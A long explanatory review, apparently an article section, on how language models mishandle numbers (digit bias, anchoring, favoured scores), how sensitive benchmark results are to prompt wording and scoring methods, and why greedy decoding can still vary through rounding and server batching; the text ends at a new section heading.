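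They then scored every neuron by how strongly it favoured each digit. Added together, these scores closely matched how often the digits appear in the training text they examined, with a correlation of 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on only ten digits, and any two lists that fall steadily from small digits to large ones will be strongly correlated. The four models in this part of the study were also not trained on that text. The researchers say they can't show that the training text caused the bias, because that would require training models on different text.

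The most direct test was to switch off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. All four models wrote fewer 1s on all four tasks. Accuracy changed little, by between −1.42 and +1.34 points, with an average of about +0.2. On linear equations, Qwen2.5-7B went from wrong to right on 5.05% of the problems, but its accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so it must have gone from right to wrong on about 4.4%.

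Shao and colleagues take the corrected answers as evidence that digit bias causes errors. The evidence would be stronger if their table of results included a comparison in which they switched off random neurons, because almost any disturbance will turn some wrong answers into right ones. When Mistral-7B had to find roots, such as the fifth root of 29,889,504, switching off the neurons linked to the bias cut the share of 1s from 21.6% to 10.7%, but the model still got less than 1% of the answers right. In that task, the bias seems to have influenced which wrong answer the model gave rather than whether it was wrong.

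These results all come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the analysis of first wrong digits works only for models that write numbers one digit at a time. It is still unclear whether the larger models of 2026 have the same bias.

### Telling digit bias from ordinary mistakes

Version 2 of the cooking problem, with the answer 88, shows how different causes would lead to different errors:

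| Error | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Copies 140 as 110 | Digit bias, since copying needs no arithmetic |
| 4 × 17 = 48 | Arithmetic: the model dropped the carried 2 |
| 20 + 17 = 37 | Wrong method: the model cooked only one batch |
| Answers 45 | Memory of Version 1 |

The first kind occurs in one of the paper's examples, where a model solving an equation containing 14100 copied the number as 14110. When the neurons were switched off, the model copied it correctly.

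A single error rarely shows whether the cause is difficulty with arithmetic or digit bias, though. Dropping the carry in 4 × 17 produces a 4 where there should be a 6, so someone who simply counts wrong digits that are too small would attribute the error to digit bias. Separating the two causes requires many versions of a problem. If arithmetic is the difficulty, errors should increase with the number of digits and carries, and largely disappear when a computer does the calculation. If digit bias is the cause, the model should also make errors when it only has to copy, and it should do worse when the correct digit is 9 than when it is 1, even if the calculations are equally hard.

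### Numbers the model should ignore

Some problems contain a number that has nothing to do with the answer. In another part of their study, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185. Such remarks lowered Phi-3-mini's score by more than 65% and also significantly lowered the score of o1-preview, a reasoning model. They had a much larger effect than changing the numbers in the problem. The models probably treated the remark as relevant because nearly every number in a school maths problem is needed for the answer.

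An irrelevant number can also influence an estimate without entering any calculation, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who had seen a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) adapts this question for language models. The original experiment may well be in a model's training data, so the study also uses questions about other groups of countries and several pairs of high and low numbers.

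Comparing answers after a high number and a low one shows that anchoring occurs, but measuring how far either number moved the answer requires a control prompt with no anchor. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used this control in a test of seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The models read five business scenarios, each with and without an anchor, and chose an answer from a numbered scale. Kraishan asked for ten answers to each version, then divided the shift in the average answer by the length of the scale.

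The answers moved towards the anchor by an average of 16% of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 22%. On a scale with 11 options, that is a shift of about 1.6 options. All seven models showed the effect, with averages from 11% to 20%. Part of the shift may be reasonable, because a reader might take a number in a business scenario as a hint, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. Five scenarios are too few to show how much the effect varies between kinds of question.

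More reasoning made no reliable difference to anchoring within the amounts the models wrote. Kraishan requested different limits on reasoning length, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote noticeably more when the limit was higher, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest limit. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens whatever the limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. These amounts are small for reasoning models, so much longer reasoning might still reduce anchoring.

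Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 1.5% of the scale, about a tenth of the effect, and the reduction could be chance (p = 0.057). Kraishan didn't test a direct warning to ignore the number. When the question doesn't need the number, leaving it out of the prompt is a much safer remedy.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model through which an anchor affects its answer. They gave Qwen and Llama models multiple-choice questions in which one option was correct and another matched the anchor, and measured the difference between each model's scores for those two options. High and low anchors mostly acted through the same connections within a model. The most important connections often differed between a base model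 and its instruction-tuned version, which suggests that later training changes how anchoring works inside a model. This finding doesn't show whether that training makes anchoring stronger or weaker.

### Favourite scores

Models also favour certain numbers when they rate something. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models grade essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every one of 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5. In a larger set of 150 scores, nearly all those that weren't 3.5 or 7.5 were 1.5 or 5.5. The average was 5.03, but Claude hardly ever gave a middling score. Its explanations were sensible legal analyses, so the problem seems to lie in turning an analysis into a number. A researcher who looked only at the average, or only at the explanations, would miss it.

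Asking a model how sure it is can produce a stock answer too. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave the probability that a piece of research belonged in each of four quality grades. More than half of its replies were identical: 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, from the lowest grade to the highest. It almost always gave the lowest grade a 10% chance, although it never awarded that grade when it scored the research directly.

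The probabilities of the score tokens varied from one piece of research to the next, and most often put nearly all the weight on one of the top two grades. They may well be overconfident, but they at least depend on the research, whereas the round percentages mostly don't. A researcher who asked for the percentages twice could easily mistake the repetition for reliability.

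## How much do wording and formatting change a model's answers?

Changing a question's wording, spacing or layout can change a model's accuracy, even when the content and numbers stay the same. Published estimates of the effect range from less than one percentage point to more than 80. The kind of change explains some of that range, but much of it comes from how researchers decide whether an answer is correct.

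### What researchers change

The table gives an example of each common kind of change. A worked example is a solved question included in the prompt before the real question.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Spacing and separators | "Answer:" becomes "ANSWER -" |
| Layout | Options A, B and C become I, II and III |
| Synonyms | "a word that excludes the letter" becomes "a word that lacks the letter" |
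| Sentence structure | An active sentence becomes passive |
| Tone | The prompt gains "please" or "Respond fast!" |
| Worked examples | The prompt shows five, or none, or the same five in another order |

Unlike an extra space, a new set of worked examples gives the model information about the task. Researchers disagree about how much rewording a test should allow. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests only typos, line breaks and synonyms, on the grounds that a fully rephrased instruction is a new measuring instrument. Most studies are less strict, so some of the differences they report may reflect small changes in meaning.

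### How to measure sensitivity

The simplest measure is the gap between a model's accuracy on its best and worst prompts. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) call this gap the spread in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. If a model scores 58%, 70%, 72%, 74% and 76% on five equivalent prompts, the spread is 18 points, but it would be 6 without the worst prompt. The spread also tends to grow as researchers try more prompts, so spreads from studies that try different numbers of prompts aren't directly comparable. In Sclar and colleagues' data, going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

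The standard deviation over prompts uses every score instead of only the extremes. For the five scores above, it is 6.3 points.

A new prompt may also change which model comes out ahead. To measure this, researchers rank K models under each of two prompts and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If two neighbours out of four models swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, which in the same case is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Kendall's W compares the rankings from many prompts at once and runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for full agreement.

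None of these measures shows whether individual answers change. If a new wording corrects ten wrong answers but makes ten correct ones wrong, the model's accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed.

### The early results

Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, mostly on LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. They used rules to generate prompt formats that differed only in capitalization, spacing, separators and option numbering, and drew ten for each task. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst formats was 7.5 points, though people usually quote the 76-point gap found for LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median gap of 17.1 points and a largest gap of 87.6.

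No format suited every model. A format that did worse than another on one model also did worse on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Small edits didn't lead gradually to a better prompt either. Sclar and colleagues made chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of the chains, as it would if the three scores were in random order.

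*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested changes to the instructions instead of the format, using 20 models and 6.5 million test cases. GPT-3.5 wrote about 5,000 paraphrases for 25 tasks, and the researchers removed the faulty ones by hand. For another 14 tasks, they used paraphrases written by people. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order under different paraphrases, using Kendall's W, where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was poor on ten simple word tasks, where W was at most 0.54, and better on 15 harder tasks, where it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

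They also showed that how well a model appears to do depends on whether its score comes from its best prompt or from an average over all prompts. When each model used its best prompt, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest score on a rhyming task, at 74%. Their averages over all prompts were 17% and 15%. The best-prompt score is more useful to a developer who will settle on one prompt, and the average is more useful to a company whose users write their own.

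In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues varied five things at once: the labels on the answer options, the separators between the options, the order of the options, the phrasing, and whether the prompt included five worked examples. This gives 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each of 7,800 questions, and they published 250 million answers from small open models. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options, OLMo's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99%.

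Random guessing would score 25% on such a test, so a score of 1% can't come from ignorance. One of the orderings always puts the correct option first. A model that nearly always picks the first option would score close to 100% with that ordering and close to zero with one that never puts the correct option there. Position bias may therefore explain most of the extreme range. When Habba and colleagues averaged over everything except phrasing, the choice of phrasing changed Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 points.

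Worked examples made accuracy steadier, but scores still varied by more than 20 points on each dataset plotted. Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that the order of the examples can also matter. Sclar and colleagues avoided this complication by keeping the examples and their order fixed for each task.

Both of the larger studies also suggest that models score higher with a test's standard prompt than they typically would with other wordings. In 35 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, Mistral-7B's accuracy with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts. The OpenAI models that Mizrahi and colleagues tried scored above the estimated average with the original instructions in 72.5% of cases. One possible reason is that the models had seen the original wording in training.

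### Synonyms and sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of word choice and grammar separately. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two new versions of each question, one with synonyms and one with the same words in a different structure. The researchers then ran 23 models at temperature zero on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer in a passage. In AMEGA, it writes free-text answers about clinical cases, and another model grades them.

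| Test | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, structure | Kendall's τ, synonyms | Kendall's τ, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (percentage points) | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (points of word overlap) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on grammar. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), an older study of much weaker models, found a similar pattern when it compared the scores that models gave to sentences with similar meanings. The correlations were between 0.79 and 0.93 for active and passive versions, but only between 0.27 and 0.56 for versions with synonyms. People were far more consistent than the models on the synonym versions.

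The loss of 7.7 points on MMLU probably overstates the effect, though. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct option in a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who had learned the name might well hesitate. On SQuAD, where the rewriting had to leave the answer in the passage untouched, synonyms did little more harm than changes of structure.

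The loss of technical terms might also explain why, surprisingly, synonyms reduced accuracy on MMLU more for larger models than for smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Larger models have learned more of these terms, so replacing them would reduce accuracy more. The smallest model answered only 13% of questions correctly with the original wording, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

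Replacing words with synonyms lowered nearly every score on MMLU but left the models in almost the same order. Kostić and colleagues' claim that leaderboards are unstable is therefore too strong for that test.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrases lowered scores much less. They ran eight models on six multiple-choice tests, with questions that GPT-4o had reworded in three ways. Even with the most harmful of the three, seven of the models each lost an average of 1.2 points or less, while GPT-5 lost 5.7.

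### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results between the questions and the prompts. They scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. Write p for the share of a question's versions that the model gets right. The total variance is then exactly

variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p)

Let p be the share of a question's versions that the model gets right. The variance of p across questions reflects difficulty, because it is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The average of p(1 − p) reflects the prompt, because p(1 − p) is zero when the model gets every version of a question right or every version wrong, and largest when it gets half of them right. If one model gets every version of half the questions right and another gets half the versions of every question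 right, both can have 50% accuracy, but all the variance comes from difficulty in the first and from the prompt in the second.

In most of the open models, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance. In Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it accounted for more than a quarter. Even when the prompt accounts for half of the variance, changes in a model's result can be fairly rare. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 60%, so its total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The prompt's share is half if the model departs from its usual result on 14% of each question's versions, or about one in seven, since 0.86 × 0.14 is about 0.12.

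The prompt's share is also an upper limit, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and their figure includes any run-to-run variation. Their prompt versions include typos, split words and missing small words as well as paraphrases, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of choosing between two carefully written prompts.

They report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two adjacent models. When prompts included no worked examples, Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings was about 0.65 after they added quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and about 0.9 for the least disruptive changes.

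### Does the scoring create the effect?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from poor scoring. One common method searches the reply for an answer in a fixed form, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. Another ignores the reply and counts the option that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Those probabilities can mislead if the model would normally begin its reply with other words, such as "The answer is". They also depend heavily on the template, which, according to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, affects the model's scores for tokens more than the question does.

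Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six tests, using twelve templates for each test and greedy decoding. They scored the answers with the usual methods and then again with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each written reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, probability scoring put the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B anywhere from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't span more than about 2.5, so it probably means 1.7.)

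This is convincing for that test. Guessing would score about 25%, and a model that gets 90% right when it writes a reply doesn't lose its knowledge of science when the options are labeled with numbers instead of letters.

Rankings also became steadier under the judge. These are the average Spearman correlations between templates for the same four open models:

| Test | Probability scoring | Judge |
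|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions. Model rankings on it were far from stable, even with good scoring. The four models' scores may be too close for any ranking to hold.

A carefully written program can score answers as consistently as a judge. On a mathematics test, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 whether the program or the judge did the scoring.

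### Unreadable answers and wrong answers

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) counted unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Mehta gave four models 200 questions from each of seven tests and asked for the answers in five formats, including a bare answer, a line beginning "answer:", and JSON, a data format that programs read. Running each prompt five times produced 140,000 replies. The table shows the gap between the best and worst format, averaged over the tests.

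| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

When Mehta asked Phi-4 for JSON, it began 85% of its replies with the marks that open a block of code. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also cut every reply off after 24 tokens, which left little room when the format asked the model to reason first. Almost all of these large gaps therefore reflect whether the program could find the answer. Qwen-2.5-72B wrote answers the program could read in every format, and its accuracy hardly changed.

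An unreadable answer is a real failure for some purposes but not others. The prompt had told Phi-4 not to add such marks, and they could break software that expects plain JSON. But most of these tests are supposed to measure whether a model can answer correctly, and the marks don't show that either way.

Some of the early results probably have the same explanation. Mizrahi and colleagues asked an old OpenAI model which of two words rhymed with a third. Replacing a comma in the question with a colon raised its accuracy from 8% to 85%. Guessing would get half right, so at 8% the model was either choosing the wrong word almost every time or, more likely, writing answers that the scoring program didn't accept.

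Sclar and colleagues also found that the gap between formats depended on how they scored answers. When they checked whether a reply began with the correct answer, the median gap was 12 to 28 points, depending on the model. When they instead compared the probabilities of the valid options, which rules out unreadable answers, it was 7.5 points. The scoring method could also reverse which format was better. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when they compared probabilities, but lowered it from 61% to 33% when they matched the text.

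### Steady averages, changing answers

Better scoring doesn't remove all of the sensitivity, as Hua and colleagues' own data show. They had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. The figures for individual tests were:

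| Test | Questions with the same result under all twelve templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |

Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates barely matter. That is fair for a model's average accuracy, where changes in both directions largely cancel. A single differing result out of twelve is also enough to count a question as inconsistent. But for someone asking one hard question, a 48% chance that some equivalent template would have changed the result is substantial. Scoring errors can't explain these changes, because people judged the answers, and greedy decoding rules out most run-to-run variation.

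Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a prompt changes more answers than repeating it does. This finding also concerns individual answers, so it is compatible with Hua and colleagues' finding that averages stayed steady.

### Tasks where no program reads the answer

If rigid scoring fully explained the effect, the effect should vanish when models write freely and a judge reads the result. It nearly vanishes on AMEGA, where synonyms lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points out of 50 and the drop was statistically significant in only 9 of the 23 models.

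Wording matters more when there is no correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent a creature from another planet, and judges score how far it departs from familiar forms. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five other wordings. Because judges score the responses, a parser could not have caused the difference. However, this was the most sensitive model in the test, and it wrote only ten responses per wording. The wordings also used different terms for the creature and the planet, some of which may invite stranger ideas.

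The wording of the judge's own prompt can also cause errors. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that if two researchers get different verdicts by wording the same question to a judge differently, the verdicts partly reflect the phrasing. A test for this must also account for the judge's variation between runs. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has five judges with similarly worded prompts score the same answer, then has a model predict whether one judge's score will match those of at least three.

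This is a smaller problem for Hua and colleagues than for *AlienBench*, because comparing a reply with a known answer is much easier than rating how strange a creature is. They also checked their judge against people and against a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the results were close. The two judges differed most on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. Its accuracy over the twelve templates had a standard deviation of 2.0 points with Gemini as the judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o-mini. Both judged the same answers, so the difference must come from the judging.

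### People given the same instructions

People also react to wording, so some sensitivity may be normal. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same reworded instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for naming the emotion in it. They used a basic prompt and nine variants for each task. Ten people answered every combination of prompt and text, while each model answered 100 times.

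The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers to each variant and those to the basic prompt averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This measure is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The higher average for people doesn't mean they were more sensitive to wording, because two groups of ten people will differ by chance even if they read identical instructions. People scored about 0.3 on nearly every variant, including one that only changed a conjunction, where no model scored above 0.10.

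The standard deviation of the scores was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so which change was made affected the models much more. Some of that difference may be due to the small groups, since a lot of noise can hide real differences between the variants.

The people's offensiveness ratings did show statistically significant shifts on five of the nine variants, including those with a different scale, added definitions, or a request to say how confident they were. A different scale also changed the models' answers a great deal, but this is hardly a fault, because new labels change the question being asked.

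Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than they affect models, but the evidence is mixed. Reversing the labels significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and typos in the labels significantly changed which emotions they chose.

Tone had little effect on the models. Adding "Respond fast!" changed their offensiveness ratings by 0.06 to 0.11, about as much as the average harmless edit. An instruction to name emotions carefully had a similarly small effect on the models but significantly changed people's answers. Other models may be more sensitive to tone, since *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which polite phrases alone changed predictions.

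A researcher who wants a model to imitate human annotators might want it to react to a new scale as people do. The worrying changes are those that affect the model's answers but not people's, and the study was too small to identify many of them with confidence.

### What has improved in stronger models

Stronger models handle some changes better than others. Romanou and colleagues grouped their changes into four kinds. The table shows how many points scores fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six tests. Padding means spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt, and added context includes emotional phrases and invented roles.

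| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Padding lowered the smallest model's score by more than 20 points, but lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2. Mehta's results for Qwen-2.5-72B fit this trend, although we can't tell from one large model whether size is the reason. Damage to the words themselves has hardly become less harmful, and GPT-5 lost as many points from it as Llama 3.1 8B did. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures may overstate its losses in normal use.

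Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to small changes in a question's text. Romanou and colleagues told the model to think step by step on questions with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. Its accuracy rose overall, but the changes still lowered it by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the instruction. A judge also found that the changes made the model's written reasoning worse. If a typo leads a model to misread a question, reasoning for longer won't help much.

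Model size had mixed effects in Kostić and colleagues' study. Replacing words with synonyms lowered larger models' scores less than smaller models' on SQuAD and AMEGA, but more on MMLU, where the rewriting had replaced technical terms.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity to prompts in place. It cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. The benchmark behind that figure picks the best and worst wording separately for each question, which produces a large gap even if the differences are partly luck. The figure therefore isn't comparable with a gap between two prompts that are each used for a whole test.

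Better average performance tends to go with steadier performance. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 132,000 prompt variants. It may be partly arithmetic, because scores close to 100% have little room to vary. But they also found that prompts with precise technical terms and explicit instructions gave steadier results. A tool that rewrites prompts in this way cut the variance on coding tasks by 40.7%, which means it cut the standard deviation by about 23%.

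## Why can a tiny difference lead to a different answer?

Rewording a prompt and repeating it unchanged can both alter a model's answer through the same mechanism. At some positions in a reply, the two most probable next tokens have nearly equal scores, so a very small change in the scores can reverse their order. With greedy decoding, the model then writes the other token, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. If other models read the reply, their replies can change too.

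### A near-tie between "know" and "have"

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question twice with greedy decoding, changing only how the computer ran the model. The table shows the probabilities at the first position where the two replies differed.

| Next token | Reply that continued with "know" | Reply that continued with "have" |
|---|---|---|
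| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% |

Judging by the candidates, the previous word was probably "I". Either "I know" or "I have" could begin a correct solution, but they tend to lead to different sentences, which may lead to different methods.

The probabilities also show how small the original change was. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "know" led "have" by ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, in the first of these replies. The model ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 20 is 20.125. If the scores were around 20, "know" led by one rounding step. In the other reply, "know" no longer led, but the gaps between the other four tokens were unchanged, so one score had apparently moved by one step.

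Most small changes don't reverse the order of the top two scores, because they shift one score relative to the other by less than the lead. In Huang and Liu's experiments on Qwen3-4B, the typical lead between the digits 7 and 5 was about 20, so changing one neuron hardly ever changed the answer. Reasoning models are more likely to be affected by small changes because they write much longer replies, which gives them more chances to reach a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues also found that the lead was often minimal in these models.

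### How a new wording changes the scores

Rewording usually changes the scores by much more than rounding does. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu use calculus to study how large the change can be. Each layer of a model holds its current state as a long list of numbers, which they write as a vector h. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two vectors, h₀ and h₁. If these are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives

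log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here p(y | h) is the probability of the next token y, and g is the gradient, which lists how fast the log probability of y changes with each number in h₀. The product on the right can't be larger than the length of g times the length of h₁ − h₀, a rule known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So, to the same approximation,

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

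The length of g measures how strongly the token's probability responds to a change in the state. The other factor is the distance between the states that the two prompts produce. If the product of these two factors were close to zero, both prompts would give the token nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions in 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two versions of a question grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier they used for comparison instead moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they don't bring equivalent prompts closer together.

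The measurements show only that the difference in probability could be large, because they give a high upper bound. The difference reaches that bound only if the state moves in exactly the direction of the gradient. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a move in a random direction would typically have about 2% of that effect. The tangent is also reliable only for small moves, and a distance of 70 may be too large.

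Another problem is that some templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last option. The correct letter can therefore be a less likely next token in some templates even if the model eventually gives the same answer. Hua and colleagues pointed out this weakness of probability scoring.

Liu and Chu also ran a more direct test, in which they copied the state at one layer from the run with one wording into the run with another, then let the model finish. On a set of school science questions, Qwen1.5-4B's log probability for the correct answer originally differed by an average of 2.49 between wordings, a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the gap to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The gap shrank in all 11 models.

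So the wording affects the answer through the difference between the states. But almost any theory would predict this result, because copying the state makes the two computations more alike. The result doesn't show that training a model to give equivalent prompts similar states would make its answers more consistent.

Typos usually moved the state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. A typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves the rest of the prompt intact. Romanou and colleagues similarly found that the models they tested lost more accuracy from damaged words than from paraphrases.

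### Why an unchanged prompt can give different answers

Two runs of the same prompt start from identical input, so any difference at temperature zero must come from the computation. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

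The order of addition can also change the total in BF16. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0000001 in FP32, so BF16 rounds much more coarsely. A model adds up thousands of products to compute a single number in its state, so such differences have many chances to arise.

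It is less obvious why the order of additions would change when the prompt and model stay the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, disputes the common explanation that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once and combines the results in whatever order they finish. It argues that this does not happen when models generate text. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) supports this, because each of the 60 prompts in its test got an identical reply when repeated in exactly the same way.

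According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is the number of other people using the service. A server collects requests that arrive around the same time into a batch and processes them together. When the batch is large, each core of the GPU can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add their subtotals, which changes the order of the additions. The content of other people's prompts doesn't enter the calculation. The server follows fixed rules, but the result looks random to users because they can't see how busy the server is.

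To see how much this matters, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, ending with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The replies diverged further at later points where the top tokens were nearly tied.

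The company then changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies became identical. This is strong evidence for the company's explanation, because the model, the prompt and the number format stayed the same.

Longer replies are more likely to diverge. In *Vega-Fafnir*, processing prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time changed 69% of 150 replies within 128 tokens. Another test used a common method for speeding up generation, in which the model checks several proposed tokens at once. Checking four at a time changed 32% of the replies by token 64 and 60% by token 128. If the risk were the same at every token, 32% by token 64 would become 54% by token 128, so the risk seems to have stayed roughly constant or risen a little. Figures for how often greedy decoding varies are therefore hard to interpret without the length of the replies.

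### How much rounding changes test results

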